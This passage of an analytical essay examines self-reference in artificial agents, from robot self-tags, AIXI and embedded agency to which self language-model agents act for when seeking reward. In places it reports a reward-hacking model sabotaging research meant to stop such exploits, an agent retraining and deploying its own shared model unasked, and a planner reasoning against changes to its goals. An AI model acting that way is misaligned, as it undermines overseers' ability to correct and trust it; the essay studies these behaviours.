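They illustrate step 2 with the description "the first type 17 robot constructed". This might work in a closed environment that the designer knows well. The robot's goal could be that the first type 17 robot has a full battery, and it could store what it sees as "a chair one metre from the first type 17 robot". But suppose it finds out that the factory built another type 17 robot before it. Everything it has learned by looking around is then in doubt, because it stored the positions of things relative to what turns out to be another machine.

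Even while the description is true, it already works like a fixed label. The robot has to assume automatically that the things it sees surround the first type 17 robot. If it first had to search its field of view for a robot that fitted the description, it couldn't yet say where anything was.

Step 3 applies even to a robot with no goals about itself. A robot whose only goal is a clean floor still has to identify which arm it can move, and detect whether the arm moved because the robot moved it or because someone bumped into it.

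Ismael and Pollock also describe a robot whose cameras hang in the corners of a room and whose computer is in a box on the ceiling. It controls robot hands that drive around the floor on electric carts. The cameras deliver positions in a frame fixed to the room. The robot can feel how its hands are moving, so it can work out which hands on camera are its own by comparing the movements, much as players did in the self-finding games. It can then learn that backing those hands up to a wall socket relieves its "hunger". Like the agent in the coin game, this robot has *de se* goals without egocentric vision.

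Suppose now that someone replaces the robot's hands every night. The robot remembers working with yesterday's hands and plans to work with tomorrow's, so it can't be identical with any set of hands. It has no beliefs about where it is, because it never needs any. Ismael and Pollock conclude that nothing in the robot's design requires its "I" to refer to anything. Its belief "I exist" would be false, and they suspect that people are in the same position.

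That last step doesn't seem to follow. A ship keeps its name when its planks are replaced, and the robot's "I" might similarly refer to a system whose parts change. But the dispute matters less for the robot's goals than it seems to, because we only need a rule for which batteries count to decide whether the goal "that I am charged" has succeeded. The engineers can count the batteries in whichever hands the computer controls at the time, without agreeing on what the robot is.

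### Would a name do the same work?

Step 2 is an argument against descriptions, and a proper name isn't a description. Suppose a designer names the robot R17. The robot stores what it sees relative to R17, its goals are about R17's battery, and its motors carry out the commands addressed to R17. If the factory records are wrong, the name still refers to the same robot.

This robot has everything that Ismael and Pollock's argument requires. They say the robot most directly needs a dedicated computer symbol that its program treats in special ways, and "R17" is such a symbol. It is also very close to Millikan's @RM. A name plus wiring is therefore enough, although the wiring matters more than the name.

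The trouble starts when the same name also has a public use. Suppose the building's map lists robot R17 at (2, 1) and robot R18 at (5, 2), both facing north, and the charger at (4, 4). An engineer moves the program from R17 into R18's body and changes nothing else. The program looks up R17 on the map and makes the same plan as before, which is to go forward three times, turn right and go forward twice. R18's motors carry out the plan, so R18 drives to the north wall, turns right and pushes against the east wall.

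The engineer could repair this in two ways. She could replace "R17" with "R18" throughout the program, in which case the name functions as a variable whose current value is the self-tag. Or she could keep "R17" as the inner symbol and add the entry "R17 is the robot that the map lists as R18". That entry is an identificatory belief, and the inner "R17" now works like "I". Either way, the program must distinguish the symbol tied to its own sensors and motors from the names on the map. A robot whose program never leaves its body can use one name for both.

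### An agent with no place in its own world

The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent has no self-tag at all. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a reinforcement-learning agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment it might be in. At step k, it chooses

aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

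where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a hypothesis about how the environment works, and U is a computer that can run any program. The program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations, o, and rewards, r. AIXI keeps the programs whose output matches both the history so far and the future it is considering. It gives each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight and simpler hypotheses count for more. The sums and maxima on the left cover the remaining steps up to step m. At each step, the sums average over what the agent might observe, and the maxima select the best action. AIXI then takes the first action of the best plan.

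AIXI's formula has symbols for actions, observations, rewards and environments, but none for where the agent is. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that AIXI treats the environment as if it had a slot for the agent to fit into, where actions go in and observations come out.

The hypotheses specify the agent's location. Suppose one program, q_A, describes the room with robots A and B, feeds the actions to A's wheels and outputs the view from A's camera. Another program, q_B, describes the same room but uses B's wheels and camera. If the programs are equally long, they start with equal weight. If the first observation is "charger three squares ahead and two to the right", which q_A predicted and q_B did not, AIXI rules out q_B and acts as A, even though it has no term for itself.

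The two programs correspond to one world with two different centres, like the world of Lewis's two gods. Despite its power, AIXI resembles the docking policy in that its inputs and outputs determine which agent it is, and it never has to represent this fact.

AIXI can't have a correct model of its own thinking. Every program q takes the actions as a free input, so no hypothesis includes the process that chooses them. A programmer couldn't fix this by adding a suitable q, because every q is a computer program and AIXI is uncomputable. AIXI might learn that the rewards stop after its robot falls downstairs, but it has no hypothesis in which a fall damages its processor and makes it choose differently.

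Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and is made of the same stuff. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she can examine and alter her own parts. There may also be copies of her elsewhere, in which case it isn't clear which outputs count as hers. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but Demski and Garrabrant's survey is largely a list of reasons why nobody has an equally good theory of agents like Emmy.

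Demski and Garrabrant discuss one proposal in which an agent has introspective knowledge of itself, hypotheses about the universe as seen from outside, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. For a robot, the bridge might be that the readings it receives come from the camera on robot A. This is an identificatory belief in Perry's sense. Demski and Garrabrant doubt whether this three-part structure is right, and remark that it certainly isn't how we imagine babies learning.

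*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and makes the agent's memory and computation part of the environment. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that its definition of intelligence still relies on a designer who considers reality from the outside and selects an agent to put into it.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, keep much of AIXI's mathematics but change what a hypothesis covers. An AIXI hypothesis gives the probability of the next observation and reward once the agent has acted. A hypothesis in the new theory, which they call a *universe* and write as λ, also gives the probability of the agent's own next action:

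λ(aₜ | h) and λ(eₜ | h, aₜ),

where h is the history so far and eₜ is the observation and reward that follow the action. The agent is uncertain about which universe it is in, and therefore about what it will do. When it acts, it learns something from its own action.

The two robots with help buttons show what difference this makes. Pressing costs a robot 1 point and gives the other robot 3. Suppose robot A considers two universes equally likely. In the first, each robot presses with probability 0.9, and in the second, each presses with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, if A presses, the weight of the first universe becomes

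(½ · 0.9) / (½ · 0.9 + ½ · 0.1) = 0.9.

If A presses, the probability that B presses is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. If A doesn't press, the same calculation gives 0.18. A's expected score is −1 + 3 · 0.82 = 1.46 points if it presses and 3 · 0.18 = 0.54 if it doesn't, so it presses.

A planner that treats its action as an intervention from outside leaves the probability that B presses at ½ whatever it does, because pressing A's button does nothing to B's. It expects 0.5 points from pressing and 1.5 from not pressing, so it doesn't press. Philosophers call this way of choosing *causal* decision theory. They call it *evidential* decision theory when the planner treats its own action as evidence about B's, and they have argued for decades about which is rational. Demski and Garrabrant connect the dispute with where an agent draws the boundary around itself, since it might think that it controls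 both copies' actions or only its own.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, ideal agents settle into behaviour that is optimal by their own beliefs. The main condition is that each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, which is hard to arrange when agents reason about each other. If the designer adds one agent's actual policy to its rival's hypotheses, the rival's best policy may change, and the first agent's hypotheses may not include the new one. The researchers show that suitable sets of hypotheses exist, using an idealised mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.

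An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps that prediction separate from its model of the environment, so it can't learn about other agents from its own actions. An agent in the new theory can, because a single hypothesis covers both its actions and its environment.

Even so, the new agents don't have to find themselves on a map. A history h contains the actions and observations of one agent, which Meulemans and colleagues call the *ego-agent*. Predicting what I will do next is therefore different from working out which robot on the map I am. Robot A presses the button because it expects more points for itself, so its cooperation with B still serves a *de se* goal.

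### Moving a goal into a larger model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the world model under which it acquired that goal. An agent that knows only classical physics might have a goal about the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects. AIXI avoids the problem because its goal is about its reward input, which is the same in every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent usually care about the world, not the agent's inputs.

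His proposal is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. Let φ(s′ | s) be the probability with which the translation assigns the old state s′ to the new state s. If U₀ is the old utility, the new one is

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U₀(s′),

where the sum runs over the old states. A good translation preserves predictions: if we translate a state, predict the effect of an action in the other model and translate back, we should get roughly what the first model predicts. It should also agree about what the agent will sense.

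De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It believes that the corridor has four squares, then discovers that there are five. A search program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The new utility was 1 for the right-hand square and 0 for all the others, as most people would expect.

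This is one very small example, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It is still useful here because no part of the corridor model stands for the agent. Each state is just the square the agent is standing on, so the agent's goal is implicitly *de se*.

Suppose the new model also contains a second robot. A state is now a pair (a, b), where a is robot A's square and b is robot B's, so there are 25 states. The agent's commands move A, and its sensors report A's position. A translation that keeps a and ignores b predicts these reports correctly, while one that keeps b instead does not. De Blanc's test therefore favours the translation that keeps a, and the new utility is 1 whenever a = 5.

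That utility function refers to A's position without identifying A as the agent's own robot. If an engineer copies the program and this function into B, the copy will try to get A to the right end. If the copy instead repeats the translation from the old goal, using B's sensors and motors, it will try to get B there. So the same method can turn an implicit goal into a *de re* one or keep it *de se*, depending on whether the agent stores the translated utility function or the translation procedure. De Blanc leaves the problem of replacing sensors and motors to others.

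### A copy on the way to the charger

Suppose an agent is driving robot A to a charger that has room for one robot. Before it arrives, an engineer copies its weights, memory and goal into robot B, which is nearer to the charger. Both copies have an accurate map, and each knows which robot it controls. As before, driving uses a little battery. What the copies do next depends on what the original goal has become.

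| Goal after the copying | The copy in A | The copy in B | If robot C, with other software, is nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *De se*: "that I reach the charger" | Races B | Drives to the charger | Both copies race C |
| *De re*, about a body: "that robot A reaches it" | Drives to the charger | Stays out of A's way | A races C, and B tries to hold C up |
| *De re*, about weights: "that a robot with these weights reaches it" | Leaves it to B | Drives to the charger | B races C |
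| Agent-neutral: "that the charger is reached" | Leaves it to B | Drives to the charger | Both copies leave it to C |

The table follows from stipulating the goals. It isn't a record of an experiment.

For the goal to stay *de se*, each copy has to apply it to the robot that its own self-tag marks. The copy in B must first move its tag from A to B, and it has a strong practical reason to do so, because otherwise it will send B's motors plans made for A. But even after the copy moves the tag that its planner uses for control, its goal may still be about A, in which case it can drive B well while trying to get A charged. This mistake is not exposed by bad driving, as a wrong control tag would be.

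The goal becomes *de re* if the agent replaced "I" with something more specific when it stored the goal, as in the corridor with two robots. It is fairly clear what the replacement would be for a robot with one body, but much less clear for software. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses the legal problem of establishing which AI caused a harm, and points out that AI agents have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. What looks like one agent today is often several instances running on more than one model, so a goal about "this agent" might not refer to any single thing.

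Weights are a more portable choice, but they change with training. Ward asks whether every copy of a model's weights would be the same individual, and what we should say if one copy were trained a little further. This matters in practice for the third goal in the table, because if B's weights change slightly on the way, A has to decide whether B still counts as the same individual.

Even a memory address is ambiguous. Suppose the goal is for the robot in slot 7 of the object list to reach the charger. Each copy has its own slot 7. If the program always uses that slot for the robot it controls, the slot holds a different robot in each copy, and the goal is *de se*. If slot 7 still holds the entry for A in both copies, the goal is about A. If the address includes the serial number of a particular computer, both copies will look up the same entry.

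The agent-neutral goal requires that no particular robot matters. Training on shared rewards could favour behaviour that fits this goal. An agent might also move partway towards it by thinking ahead. A comment on the online essay *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. The egoist prefers the second option before the copying, but the copy that chooses will take the first. The egoist therefore has a reason to change its values before it is copied.

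If the charger is worth more to whichever robot gets there sooner, the agent in A could reason the same way and decide in advance that the nearer copy should have it. But this assumes that the agent cares equally about both copies beforehand, and an agent that expects to be only the one in A wouldn't. The argument also doesn't justify the agent-neutral goal, because it gives the agent a reason to care about its copies but not about C.

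Agents have learned which figure they control, as in the grid games. Those games don't show which of the four goals such an agent has, because the player earns points for what its own figure does and never has to choose between its own figure and a copy's. A better test would be to copy a trained planner halfway through its task, give both copies time to find out which robot they control, and then observe whether they race, cooperate or both work for the original. The test should include a robot with different software, because the last two goals differ only in that case.

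### Goals that change on reflection

In the cases so far, the goal changed because a model changed or because someone copied the agent. Ward raises the possibility that an agent could also change its goal by thinking about it. In what he calls *self-reflection*, an agent looks at itself as one agent in the world, evaluates its goals and where they came from, and may change them as a result. He distinguishes this from knowing facts about oneself and from knowing that those facts apply to oneself. He thinks researchers have neglected self-reflection because they usually assume that an agent's goals are fixed.

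A map showing two identical robots, A and B, could prompt such a change. The agent in A might notice that B runs the same program and needs a charge just as badly, and find no reason on the map to prefer A. An agent-neutral goal would then seem less arbitrary than a *de se* one. An agent might conclude this, but having a *de se* goal isn't a mistake about the map. Lewis's amnesiac could know everything about the other man in the library and still want to get out himself.

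There is also an argument that reflection should not change an agent's goals. If a planner evaluates a change of goal by its current goal, it will refuse to give up its special concern for A, because it will predict that A would then be less likely to be charged. Whether a real agent works this way depends on its design. A reactive policy, for example, doesn't evaluate changes to itself. And an agent that has always been alone with its charger may have no settled preference between "that I reach the charger" and "that the charger is reached". Choosing one would then make its goal more specific rather than replace it.

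Ward knew of no tests for this kind of self-reflection when he wrote, and thought it unclear whether any AI system of the time engaged in it. He also asks whether reasoning within a single run could produce the change, or whether the agent would have to keep learning. The answer affects how long a new goal would last in the robot in A. If the robot changes its goal in working memory while its weights stay frozen, a later copy will have the new goal if it includes that memory, but will start with the old one if it includes only the weights.

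## Which self do language-model agents act for?

A language model is a network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers first train it to predict the text of a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to act as an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a correct answer or a working program. The trained network is a policy in the same sense as the docking rule. Its observations make up a transcript of the user's messages, any tool results and the model's own earlier replies, and its action is the next token.

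The implicit centre is one running instance of the model, as it was when one policy drove two robots. Instances share the same weights, so the weights don't determine which conversation is the agent's own. If two programmers each ask the same model to delete a temporary file, two instances may write the same command, but each command deletes a file on a different computer.

Unlike the docking robot, a language model appears in its own observations, because its past replies are in the transcript. The developer's software uses a format called the chat template to mark where each turn starts and who is speaking. Much like an agent index, these marks indicate which speaker the network should continue as, so it can keep to its role without any information about what kind of model it is.

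### One name for many instances

Text about language models mostly refers to them by name. A news article might report that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, solved a problem, as if there were only one Claude, although many instances run at once and the same name covers versions released years apart. A model that learns about itself from such text learns about something much larger than the instance producing the next token.

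*Models differ in identity propensities* describes six things a language model could take itself to be. The last two columns of this table are worked out from those descriptions.

| Self | What it includes | Does it outlast the conversation? | Does it outlast an upgrade to a new version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | This conversation | No | No |
| Weights | The trained parameters | Yes | No |
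| Collective | All instances running at the same time | Yes | Only if the new instances count |
| Lineage | The model family across versions | Yes | Yes |
| Character | A typical pattern of dispositions | Yes | If the new version has it too |
| Scaffolded system | The model with its memory, tools and social context | If the memory lasts | Perhaps |

Suppose a user mentions, halfway through a task, that the developer will replace the model next week. If the model takes itself to be the instance, the news is irrelevant, because the conversation will be over by then. If it takes itself to be the weights, the news is about its own end. If it takes itself to be the lineage, it will continue as the new model. Lewis's gods knew what sort of thing they were but not which one. Here the instance, the weights and the lineage all exist in the same world, and it is unsettled which sort of thing belongs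 at the centre.

The number of selves is a further question. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. Gorbachev writes in *Compound Agents Agenda* that it is far from clear what an agent's self would consist of, and that there are some theories but few experiments.

### On-episode and beyond-episode reward

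The difference matters most for a model whose goal is reward itself. "That I receive the reward" is a *de se* goal, so what satisfies it depends on what "I" includes. An *on-episode* reward-seeker wants high reward in the current training episode, while a *beyond-episode* reward-seeker wants it for a larger self, such as every instance with the same weights.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode may not match a single conversation. If a model does some work and then earns a separate reward for checking it, the work and the check are two episodes, even in a single transcript. Several transcripts that earn one reward together are one episode.

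Since both kinds of model want reward, a single number can express the difference between them. Let R_k be the reward in the current episode, and suppose the model acts to increase

R_k + w · Σ R_j,

where the sum runs over the other episodes that use the same weights. An on-episode reward-seeker has w = 0, and one that cares equally about all these episodes has w = 1.

Suppose two instances work on different parts of one program and earn separate rewards. The first could tidy a file that the second needs, which would lower its own reward by 1 point and raise the second's by 3. Helping changes the total by −1 + 3w, so the model helps if w is above ⅓. But because the rewards are separate, training makes helping rarer whatever w is, as it did with the robots' help buttons. Training therefore favours the narrow self. It also discourages an instance from spending effort to make later episodes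 easier.

When episodes don't interact, the model's actions in episode k don't affect the reward R_j of any other episode. The same actions are then best for every value of w, so training can't select between values, just as it couldn't select between a *de se* goal and an agent-neutral one for a robot alone in a room. Much reinforcement learning for language models is like this, because each instance solves one self-contained problem.

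In that case, ideas from earlier stages of training may determine which self a model acts for. Pretraining text describes a model as a single named entity, and some developers then train a consistent character into all its instances. If this character training comes before most of the reinforcement learning, a model that comes to value reward may value it for the named model as a whole.

Two considerations still favor the narrow self. Thinking about other episodes takes effort, which earns no reward if the episodes are isolated. And because both motives aim at reward, a small change in the model's concept of itself might be enough to turn the wide motive into the narrow one. The reverse change is easy for the same reason, and could happen if, for example, instances leave notes for each other after training has ended.

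In 2026, one author tentatively estimated that near-future models, if they seek reward, have a 55 per cent chance of being the on-episode kind and a 45 per cent chance of being the beyond-episode kind. This was a judgement based partly on the author's guess that models' concept of self is easy to change, and partly on the expectation that episodes will interact more in future training. The split is so close to even that it gives little reason to expect one kind over the other.

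The self could also be narrower than an episode. As Redwood Research explains, basic policy-gradient training reinforces the action at step t in proportion to its *return*,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. An agent might care only about the return on its current action. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent can have 1 point now or 1.2 points two steps later. The returns are 1 and 0.9² · 1.2 = 0.97, so it takes the point now, while an agent that cared about the episode's total would wait. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. If γ is 1, every action then has the same return, and the two agents behave alike.

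### Sub-agents and summaries

The AI safety researcher Alex Meinke doubts the case for the narrow self. He finds it plausible that training several agents against each other would favour it, but he argues that two other arrangements reward an instance for identifying with other instances of the same model. In the first, a language-model agent dispatches sub-agents, as it often does, which are further instances that each do part of the task. The second is compaction, which is used when the transcript of a long task outgrows what the network can read at once. The software replaces the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there. Meinke expects current training to include substantially more of these two arrangements than of competition between agents.

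Suppose a summary contains the sentence "I have repaired the login page and will test it next". The instance that reads it can't see the transcript in which the repair happened, so it has only the summary to rely on. To continue the task, it has to treat the "I" as itself, or at least adopt the plan as its own. The implicit centre is then a chain of transcripts rather than a single transcript.

Meinke's point seems right, but it doesn't establish beyond-episode reward-seeking. By Redwood Research's definition, sub-agents that earn a reward together are in the same episode. If the two instances working on the program shared their rewards, training would make helping more common, even in a model with w = 0. So this kind of training widens the self from one transcript to one episode. Avalon-M1's organisation of nine agents, which all got the same advantage, is an example of a very wide episode.

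A model might learn to treat every instance of itself as a partner, including those that work for other people. It might equally learn to cooperate only with instances on its own task. Meinke describes the likely result as a "non-indexical 'meta-goal' across instances". But the goal "that we finish this task" would be enough for the training he describes, and it is still a *de se* goal, like the one OpenAI Five's heroes shared.

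He also argues that pretraining might favour goals about something in the world over goals about what happens within one run. His evidence is an experiment in which a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward also sabotaged research meant to prevent such exploits. He interprets the sabotage as an attempt to make reward easier for future instances to get. He calls this mild evidence, which is about right, because the same behaviour might have come from a model whose goal was for such exploits to happen wherever they could, or from one that had learned to play the part of an uncooperative AI.

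OpenAI reports that during reinforcement learning, an internal model sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models.

An agent's action can affect its later instances without being done for their sake. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which one model powered both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language. At first, the application got none of its test queries right. When the researchers asked the agent to fix the wrong answers, it retrained the shared model and put the new version into service, which changed its own future instances as well as the application. Nobody had told it to train anything. The task it had been given is enough to explain what it did, though one could also call this an agent improving itself.

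### Telling a model what it is

A developer can describe the model in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the transcript. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Douglas and colleagues (2026) showed that how a prompt frames a model's identity can influence the model's behaviour and its reports about itself. Telling a model to identify with something larger or smaller can change its actions as much as giving it a different goal.

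This is better evidence than a model's opinions about identity because it concerns what models do, but it fits two explanations. The prompt might change which self the model acts for while leaving its goals the same. Or the model might treat the prompt as a hint about what kind of character to play, and a character who identifies with its weights might resist losing them. In the second case, the prompt changes the model's goals directly, and the word "self" matters only as part of the hint.

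*Models differ in identity propensities*, from the same project, measured how models rate different identities. In the first experiment, the researchers gave each of 15 models a system prompt with one of seven identities, told it that they might switch its identity, and asked it to rate a switch to each of the seven. They ran every combination ten times, in random order and without the identities' names.

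| Identity on offer | Average rating (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|
| Weights | +0.59 |
| Weights, in different words | +0.58 |
| Character | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research programme | −0.81 |
| A list of rules | −0.96 |
| Weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The first two ratings are nearly equal, so the models were responding to the descriptions' meaning rather than their wording. The contradictory version claimed, among other things, that each instance was both fully the model and a completely separate entity.

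The second experiment used 13 of the models and the six selves in the earlier table, plus a minimal prompt containing only the model's name and a statement that it was an AI assistant. With the minimal prompt, 11 of the 13 rated Character highest, at an average of 4.1 out of 5. But models that had already been given a page-long description of one of the six selves made that self their top choice 75 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the self. Those told that they were the instance rated that identity 4.95, and those told that they were the character rated theirs 4.96.

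The exceptions show that training matters too. When a prompt gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the Collective identity, it never chose to keep it. With the minimal prompt, xAI's Grok 4.1 rated Character 4.82 and Instance 1.18, the widest gap of any model. Yet it defended its assigned identity more strongly than the other models did, whichever identity that was.

An identity that survives this kind of questioning does not necessarily suit the model. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* found that models may hold on to contradictory identities too, and that a weaker version of the pattern appears even in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model may want to keep an identity largely because the prompt contains it.

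All these numbers are ratings, and a model can rate its weights 5 out of 5 without giving up any reward to help another instance with the same weights.

### Which model do you think you are?

Without a system prompt, a model has to answer questions about its identity from what it learned in training. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models in December 2026, "Which AI model do you think you are?" Each model could make several guesses and give each one a probability. The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier within it (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus for Anthropic's models) or their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5).

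In an ordinary chat window they would have got this right, because the system prompt there contains the information. The correct answer comes from the input, much as a robot's place on the map came from the index its designer sent it.

Variengien also asked models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of overall capability. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, and recent models generally guessed too low. Letting models search the web and write code to test themselves barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released later.

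Variengien stresses that these are quick results, but the proposed explanation is sensible. A model's picture of itself may come more from text about earlier models than from its own behaviour. Reinforcement learning could easily leave that picture unchanged, because it rewards a model for solving hard problems, and a policy can get much better at solving them without storing the fact that it has improved.

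Some models don't even get the family right. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports on 190 models that answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each and without a system prompt. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once. That sounds worse than it is, since each model had 320 chances. If a model gives a wrong name in 0.3 per cent of its answers, the probability of at least one in 320 is

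1 − 0.997³²⁰ = 0.62.

Although 8 per cent of all answers gave a wrong name, the median model was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name, it nearly always claimed to be Claude, perhaps because its training data included many of Claude's answers. Other models claimed a dozen or more different names.

Models aren't good at recognising their own writing either. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that when models were asked which model had produced a text, 97.7 per cent of their guesses went to the GPT and Claude families, which made up only 40 per cent of the sources.

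### The right position and the wrong name

An earlier survey, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, found that DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a wrong name most often, 77 per cent of the time. Its close relative DeepSeek V3.2 is the model that found its own figure in the grid game with one key press. Finding out what its actions move is a different ability from knowing its name, and pressing a key gives a model evidence only about what its actions move.

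Suppose Kimi K2.5 is repairing a program while believing that it is Claude. It reads an error message, edits a file and runs a test. The edits reach the right computer because the connection between the instance and its tools doesn't depend on the name it uses for itself. When it writes "I have fixed the error", the sentence is true because "I" refers to the instance that fixed it. Its false belief that it is Claude is what Perry calls an identificatory belief, one level above the beliefs that guide its edits.

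The mistake matters as soon as the task uses the name. If the instance works with others, and a message asks Claude to merge the changes and Kimi to wait, it will merge them when it should wait. The program that an engineer moved from R17 into R18 failed in the same way. An instance that plans its work around Claude's strengths could also take on the wrong jobs. A line in the system prompt would prevent both errors without changing how the instance edits files.

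On the other hand, we learn little about what a model pursues when it gives its correct name. We would expect to hear "I am Claude Opus 5.5" from a model with w = 0 and from one with w = 1. The sentence names the model in both cases but doesn't show whose reward the model cares about.

The same model's answers about its identity can also change with the formatting of its input, which has nothing to do with goals. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) compared eight open models with and without their chat templates. With the template, the models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel". In three of the models, Maczan found a pattern of internal activity that controls this. Adding the pattern brought the disclaimers back without the template, while a random pattern of the same size had little effect.

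In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad changed the internal activity of three open models and asked them to report on states resembling emotions. Misleading examples in the prompt pulled the reports towards the wrong answer even though the internal change stayed the same. Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) reviews a year of experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers insert into their activity. The results were "fairly messy", and other factors could account for much of what looked like introspection. Shiller adds that outsiders can't directly test the most promising models.

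The models in *Some models don't identify with their official name* were asked how they knew who they were, and they disagreed about what would count as knowing. Kimi K2 Thinking replied that its identity was fixed by how it was built and trained, so no argument could change it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 conceded that it couldn't inspect its weights to check its identity.

It would be more informative to make a model choose. A researcher could let an instance give up 1 point on its own task so that another instance gains 3, and vary who the other one is:

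| The other instance | Self is the episode | Self is the weights | Self is the lineage | Agent-neutral goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent that shares its reward | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The same weights, on a stranger's task | Doesn't | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A newer version of the model | Doesn't | Doesn't | Helps | Helps |
| Another company's model | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't | Helps |

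The model would have to believe that the points were real, and the prompt couldn't ask it to be helpful, since an assistant that helps whenever someone asks would appear to have an agent-neutral goal. The researcher could then repeat the test with a false name in the system prompt. If an instance of Kimi that believes it is Claude starts making sacrifices for Claude, the name determines whom it acts for. If it still helps only the sub-agents that share its reward, the name affects only how it describes itself.
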